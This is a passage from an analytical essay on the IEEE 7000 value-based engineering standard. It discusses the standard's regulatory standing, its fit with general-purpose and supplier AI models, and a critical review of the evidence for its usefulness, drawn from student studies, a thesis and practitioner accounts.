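A company can follow IEEE 7000 in full and still break the law. The legal notices in the standard state that compliance with an IEEE standard "does not constitute compliance to any applicable regulatory requirements". Users have to find out which laws apply. The IEEE also makes its standards available for governments to cite in legislation, so a law could make IEEE 7000 binding.

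Under the EU's AI Act, if an AI system meets a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised only when a European standards organisation adopts it at the European Commission's request and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by the IEEE and adoption by ISO do not make a standard harmonised.

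Using the method may save a company some effort in complying with the AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and keep technical documentation. A Value Register already contains threats, controls and the reasons for choosing them. The company would still have to check this material against the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as the quality of training data in much more detail.

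### Models without a known use

The documented projects all concern systems with a fairly definite purpose. VBE is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which can write code, tutor a child or comfort someone in grief, because the method depends on knowing the context of use.

Spiekermann and Winkler use the example of a household robot to show why context matters. The robot's one rule is to always tell the truth, and it works in a home where a political dissident is hiding from an oppressive regime. When the police come to the door, the robot tells them where the dissident is hiding. To avoid such failures, a team should visit the places where people will use the system, or at least imagine them in detail, assuming that the system has a large market share.

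Spiekermann and Winkler anticipate the objection that some technology is too generic for a team to consider how it will be used. A computer vision algorithm, for example, might be used to recognise cancer or to guide a military drone. In Project Maven, Google's engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that the military was going to use their generic vision technology. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend that a team consider scenarios of use as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there.

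This answer suits technology that needs a separate round of training for each field. A team that trains a vision algorithm on medical images knows it is for medicine and can still change it. A company using a large language model often just writes instructions in plain language and connects the model to its own data. By then the model's developer has already decided what the model learned from, what it refuses and how it replies to a user who says she is sad. The developer made these decisions without knowing the context, and the company, which does know it, has little control over the model.

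A developer could still follow the first half of the recommendation by picking several likely uses, such as tutoring and medical advice, and collecting values from the people each would affect. Admitting uncertainty would probably matter in all of these uses and could become a requirement for the model. Bluntness might help a programmer but hurt someone in mourning, so the developer could make it adjustable. The number of people to consult would be a problem, however. Spiekermann and Winkler want an international launch to involve stakeholder representatives from every region where people will use the system, and companies release general-purpose models in most of the world at once.

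The objection is also weaker for finished products than for the models inside them. A voice assistant can talk about nearly anything, yet Spiekermann uses one as a main example because its developers know it will be used in family homes, where children will hear it.

For general-purpose models, the monitoring that VBE requires after launch may matter more than the initial analysis, because users find purposes for them that no workshop would have suggested. But Spiekermann and Winkler warn that an organisation applying VBE to an existing system must be ready to invest heavily, because the results often call for a different architecture. The developer of a large model might have to repeat expensive training.

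The standard may not address any of this soon. The IEEE approved it in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and lists no active projects for the working group that developed it (IEEE, 2021).

### Models from a supplier

Under VBE, a company is responsible for the values of its suppliers, at least those it deals with directly, so it needs some control over each of them. In the closest arrangement, the partners build and manage their systems as one. Spiekermann and Winkler also accept a looser arrangement, in which the suppliers stay independent but recognise joint goals, including value goals, and name people responsible for those goals. In both cases, the company should be able to access the parts of the suppliers' systems that its own system relies on.

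A firm that builds a product on another company's AI model usually has neither arrangement. Under standard terms, it sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. It cannot inspect the training data, and the developer may change the model without consulting the firm. TM had similar trouble with off-the-shelf commercial services, but those did not give medical advice.

Spiekermann and Winkler accept that a company may have to give up a preferred supplier or build a component itself. Few companies can afford to train a large language model, so a more realistic choice is a model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are public. A company can run such a model on its own computers, keep its customers' data there, train the model further and decide when to change versions. But it can't determine from the weights alone what the model was trained on or whose values guided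 the training.

A firm without access can at least test behaviour. If an EVR has a threshold, such as the share of patients who must understand an answer, the firm can test whether the finished product meets it without examining the inside of the model. These tests suit values that show in single conversations. They are less suited to the slow effects on character covered by VBE's virtue-ethics question, such as users becoming less patient. The firm also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

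## What evidence is there that the method is useful?

Value-based engineering (VBE) could help a team notice values and harms it would otherwise miss, lead the team to design the system differently, or make the finished system better for the people it affects. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a team can notice a harm and do nothing about it, or change a design without making the system better for those people.

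### Do teams notice more?

The main evidence comes from Bednar and Spiekermann, who had 71 master's students in information systems plan a product in two ways. Working alone, 12 students planned an app for couriers who deliver restaurant food by bike, and 24 planned a smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine platform. This gave 54 sets of answers.

The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company will add over time. They based it on new technology, competitors and what users might need. Several weeks later, after six hours of lectures on ethics, they answered VBE's three questions about the same product and named the value behind each answer.

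Coders sorted the answers into categories. An idea counted only the first time a participant mentioned it, so if a student had put privacy in the roadmap, it did not count again in the ethics task.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Three ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| New value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.02 |
| Groups of stakeholders mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 more |
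| Classes of value covered (technical, social and so on) | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The kinds of values also changed. In the roadmaps, 62% of the value ideas were technical, such as ease of use. In the ethics task, that share fell to 5%, while the share of values that matter to individuals, such as free time or control, rose from 19% to 51%.

These differences are large, but the ethical theories are only one possible explanation. Every participant did the roadmap first, so by the ethics task they had known the product for weeks and had received another six hours of teaching. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and advise caution about their significance tests. The order also worked against VBE in one respect, because participants had already used some of the obvious ideas in the roadmap.

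A more serious problem is that students were asked for product ideas in the roadmap task but explicitly for harms in the ethics task. Bednar and Spiekermann were surprised that no roadmap contained an adverse effect, and conclude that roadmaps encourage an overly optimistic view of technology. But people asked for product ideas are unlikely to list harms. The count of value ideas has a similar weakness. Students had to name a value each time in the ethics task, whereas coders often had to infer one from the roadmaps, for example by counting encryption as an idea about security.

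The ethics task also consisted of three questions. The utilitarian question about consequences produced 9.33 of the 17.78 new value ideas, the virtue question 5.94 and the duty question 2.50. The utilitarian question alone produced about 1.7 times as many ideas as the roadmap. A plain request to list the harms and benefits for everyone affected, with no moral philosophy, might have done nearly as well. Many projects in value sensitive design (VSD) already include such an analysis, so VSD would have been a more demanding comparison than the roadmap.

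Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmaps because companies use them. In a survey they cite, 89% of product managers said they maintain one. This is a fair reason if the aim is to test whether VBE's questions add something to ordinary practice, but the choice doesn't help separate the effect of the theories from the effect of simply asking about harm.

Finally, the study counts ideas without rating how likely or serious the harms were, so ten trivial worries count for more than one serious danger. Bednar and Spiekermann reply that any value idea could matter in later steps, and that they had too many ideas for judges to rate. Their originality score measures only how rare an idea was. A score of 0.60 means that, on average, 40% of the participants had the same idea. Removing repeated ideas probably raised this score for the ethics task, since the ideas that students repeated from their roadmaps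 were likely to be common.

A better experiment would probably also find an increase, but perhaps not a threefold one. It would randomly assign people to use either VBE's questions or a simple list of harms and benefits, give both groups the same time and teaching, and have outside experts judge the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

The study also covers only one early step of the process. In the Business Wire press release for the launch of IEEE 7000, Spiekermann said that "test users identified ten issues per person", which is very close to the students' average of 10.02 adverse effects. If the figure comes from this study, the test users were students who answered three questions for course credit and did not use most of the standard.

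### What does each theory contribute?

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) uses the same students' answers to compare the three theories with each other. With repeated ideas counted this time, the answers contain 1,264 ideas about values: 583 from the utilitarian question, 386 from the virtue question and 295 from the duty question. Although the utilitarian question produced the most ideas, the number of different values was nearly the same for each question, at 78, 79 and 74.

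The virtue question added the most distinctive material. Students suggested that a child who always has a digital companion might lose courage, and that an app with tight delivery times might make couriers more punctual. In the data, 44 of the 47 virtues came from answers to this question, partly because it was the only one that explicitly asked for virtues. However, students mostly didn't mention effects on character when answering the utilitarian question, although it came first and asked for "all the thinkable consequences".

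The duty question produced the highest share of values that people seek for their own sake, such as freedom and equality. It also led students to repeat themselves, with more than half of the participants on each product naming privacy again. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some of them were repeating what everyone says about technology, which is far from what Kant meant by acting out of duty. They recall Hannah Arendt's account of Adolf Eichmann, who claimed to have lived by Kant's principles while uncritically adopting an evil one. They warn that people in a company could mistake growth or profit for a moral principle merely because it is the corporate norm.

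The 2022 study also reports what all three theories missed. Participants favoured mainstream values. At least a third of them named health, privacy and productivity or profit in the utilitarian analysis of every product. They also mentioned values that matter to individuals almost five times as often as social ones, and the virtue question did little to correct this. Only 1.1% of the value ideas, about 14 in all, concerned the environment, and none of those came from participants working on the telemedicine platform.

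Bednar and Spiekermann cannot tell whether the theories or their own instructions caused this gap. The students are another possible cause, and the 2022 study suggests repeating the exercise in a more collectivist culture.

Bednar and Spiekermann compared the values the students identified with the 11 themes that Anna Jobin and colleagues had found in published AI guidelines. The students covered every theme for every product, except sustainability for the telemedicine platform and transparency for the teddy bear. They also identified many values outside the 11 themes, which supports starting with open questions. But the two omissions weaken the case for doing without lists. A team that read the list afterwards would have noticed both, and transparency is important for a toy that may have a microphone and a camera.

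### Does the method change designs?

There is much less evidence on this. The students also derived product features from their values, but Bednar and Spiekermann did not assess whether those features were good. TM gave up ranking doctors only after the doctors' associations refused to cooperate. The accounts of Yoma and msg Plaut don't mention any feature that engineers built differently.

Some testimony comes from early adopters. In *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025), Bärbel Bohr and her interviewees reflect on how the standard came about and how companies first adopted it. The article appeared in *Insights*, an IEEE Software column on practitioners' experience whose editors ask contributors what worked, what didn't and whether the system went live. Practitioners can report obstacles that a method's inventors overlook. But people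 who chose a method have some reason to think well of it, and they can only guess what they would have designed without it.

Bohr is probably not an outsider either. ISO/IEC/IEEE list a Barbara Bohr among the members of the working group that wrote the standard, and Bärbel is a German pet form of Barbara. In *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024) thank Bärbel Bohr for reviewing parts of the work and mention an external reviewer "who contributed to the standard". Bärbel and Barbara Bohr are almost certainly the same person.

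Zimmermann and colleagues at a university of applied sciences in eastern Switzerland adapted IEEE 7000 for agile teams. They left out parts of the standard because it is large and general-purpose, and made other parts optional. Their main addition requires the writer of a user story to state which values the feature promotes and which it reduces. For same-day delivery, for example, the writer might note that the feature promotes customers' convenience but worsens drivers' working conditions. Developers would then see the conflict in the document they work from every day, where it is harder to overlook than in a separate register.

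Two of the three authors tried an intermediate version of the method on two of their own projects and revised it substantially in response to the results. All three then spent half a day applying the revised method to an imaginary delivery service for an online shop. They found it readable and useful, but had trouble with time management, conflicting stakeholder interests and applying the method on a larger scale. This is an encouraging sign that engineers outside Vienna think parts of the standard are worth keeping. But the authors were testing their own adaptation, and they do not report whether any product changed.

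The time the method takes also affects whether it is useful, but the available figures cover only single steps. Sorting TM's values took several days, the students had six hours of teaching before they could answer the three questions, and the Swiss workshop took half a day on a product that nobody was going to build. A company would need to know the staff hours for a whole project to judge whether the method is worth the expense.

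According to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, many members of the working group stressed that engineers do not get enough time or autonomy to work on requirements that concern values. If a company adopts the standard without giving its engineers more of both, it may produce more documents without changing the product much.

### Are the resulting systems better for people?

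The most direct test would be to build the same software twice, once with VBE and once without, and compare the effects on people. In his doctoral thesis, *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, Till Winkler (2023) writes that nobody has run such a test for any framework of this kind, although at least 18 exist. He thinks it would cost too much and that researchers could hardly control for differences in the teams' skill and motivation. Spiekermann supervised the thesis and is Winkler's frequent co-author.

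Case studies are the usual substitute for a controlled comparison, but they don't show what would have happened without the method. Teams that volunteer to try VBE may already care more about ethics than most teams, and failed projects are less likely to be published.

Winkler's objections apply mainly to full commercial systems. Researchers could randomly assign a few dozen small teams to build prototypes of the same app, with or without VBE, and ask people from the affected groups to try them without knowing which teams had used it. With enough teams, randomisation would even out most of the differences in skill. Such an experiment would not measure the effects of long use by millions of people, which VBE is particularly meant to anticipate, but it would provide much better evidence than another case study.

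Winkler instead proposes a way to evaluate frameworks without finishing any software. He starts from mediation theory, a view in the philosophy of technology that tools are never neutral because they help shape how people act and see the world. From this he derives what a framework needs. It must have sound theory and methods for:

- exploring the context of use;
- identifying stakeholders;
- discovering what they value;
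- setting priorities;
- translating values into system requirements.

He adds two supporting conditions: traceable decisions and a workplace where engineers can do this work properly. He then checks VSD and IEEE 7000 against the whole set. Among other things, he finds a theoretical gap in VSD's concept of human values, whereas IEEE 7000 uses the concept of material values that VBE takes from Scheler.

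This kind of check can expose a missing step, which helps anyone choosing between frameworks. It cannot show that a framework works, since a team may follow a complete method and still build something harmful. The criteria also suit the frameworks Winkler assesses. He writes that VSD and IEEE 7000 already put mediation theory into practice, partly without this being recognised, and "therefore should be able to meet" its demands.

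Winkler also proposes measuring the requirements that a framework produces. He would assess their ethical potential by their likely effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the technology itself. He would assess their innovative potential partly by originality. He tried these measures in an experiment that compared several starting points for writing requirements. Starting from material values led to significantly fewer functional requirements, which describe what a system should do, than starting from goals (p = .005) or from user requirements (p = .008).

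This result is only weak evidence against VBE. A few well-chosen requirements can be better than many, and some of the most important ethical value requirements, such as recruiting doctors who will treat poor patients, are not functional requirements. But the students' 17.78 value ideas are also only a count, so that result calls for the same caution.

### Is a record of effort evidence of a good result?

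Even if it is hard to measure how ethical a system is, a company can document its efforts to make it ethical. Spiekermann and Winkler write in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) that the Value Register lets organisations track their "ethical maturity" and show that they comply with the values they prioritise.

Such a record is evidence of a good outcome if the work it documents is known to produce one. A hospital's hand-washing records are good evidence of safer care because studies have shown that hand-washing prevents infections. Nobody has yet shown a similar link between following VBE and treating people better, so for now a full register is mainly evidence that the team filled it in. If customers or regulators reward the register itself, companies will also have a reason to produce impressive records with little thought behind them.

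Spiekermann and Winkler also want the register to include the results of monitoring after launch, not just a record of effort, and these results could be evidence that the method is useful. For example, if a company tested its finished product against a threshold for informed consent and published the result, outsiders could judge both the result and whether the threshold was the right one. A few published registers with results like these would strengthen the case for VBE more than many more accounts of successful workshops.

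### Who has assessed the method?

Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Spiekermann co-wrote both studies of the students and supervised Winkler's thesis, and both also belonged to the working group. They chose the comparisons and the measures, which affect the results considerably. This does not make their findings wrong, and they report several results unfavorable to VBE, such as the neglect of the environment.

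Few assessments come from outside Spiekermann's group and the working group, and these are only partly independent or only partly about the standard. Zimmermann and colleagues had Bohr's help, and Zimmermann is an editor of the column that published her article. Agbese and colleagues used a different set of cards in place of the standard's process. None of these assessments tested all of IEEE 7000 on a real product.

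The IEEE's approval of the standard shows that a broad group of experts agreed on the text, but it does not show that the method works. According to the notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE, the IEEE does not independently test "the soundness of any judgments contained in its standards". The same notice appears in all IEEE standards.

The British committee for software and systems engineering was openly sceptical. Its foreword to the British edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, published in May 2023, calls the standard professionally produced and a source of useful insight, but expresses three reservations:

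- It is difficult to treat the ethical side of system design on its own, and an existing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, already places design within a system's whole life cycle.
- The committee had no opportunity to make technical comments on the text.
- Organisations have not used the standard widely around the world, so users should apply it with caution.

The first reservation is debatable, because the committee itself notes that the older standard does not focus on ethics, and a team under pressure may neglect a subject that has no process of its own. The second is about how the standard was adopted, not the quality of its text, but the fast track to an international standard did bypass at least one group of qualified reviewers. The third was a fair description in 2023. The Austrian certificates issued since then are evidence of interest in the standard, but not of its effects. The committee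 hopes to comment at the standard's next review, which must happen by 2031 under the IEEE's ten-year rule.
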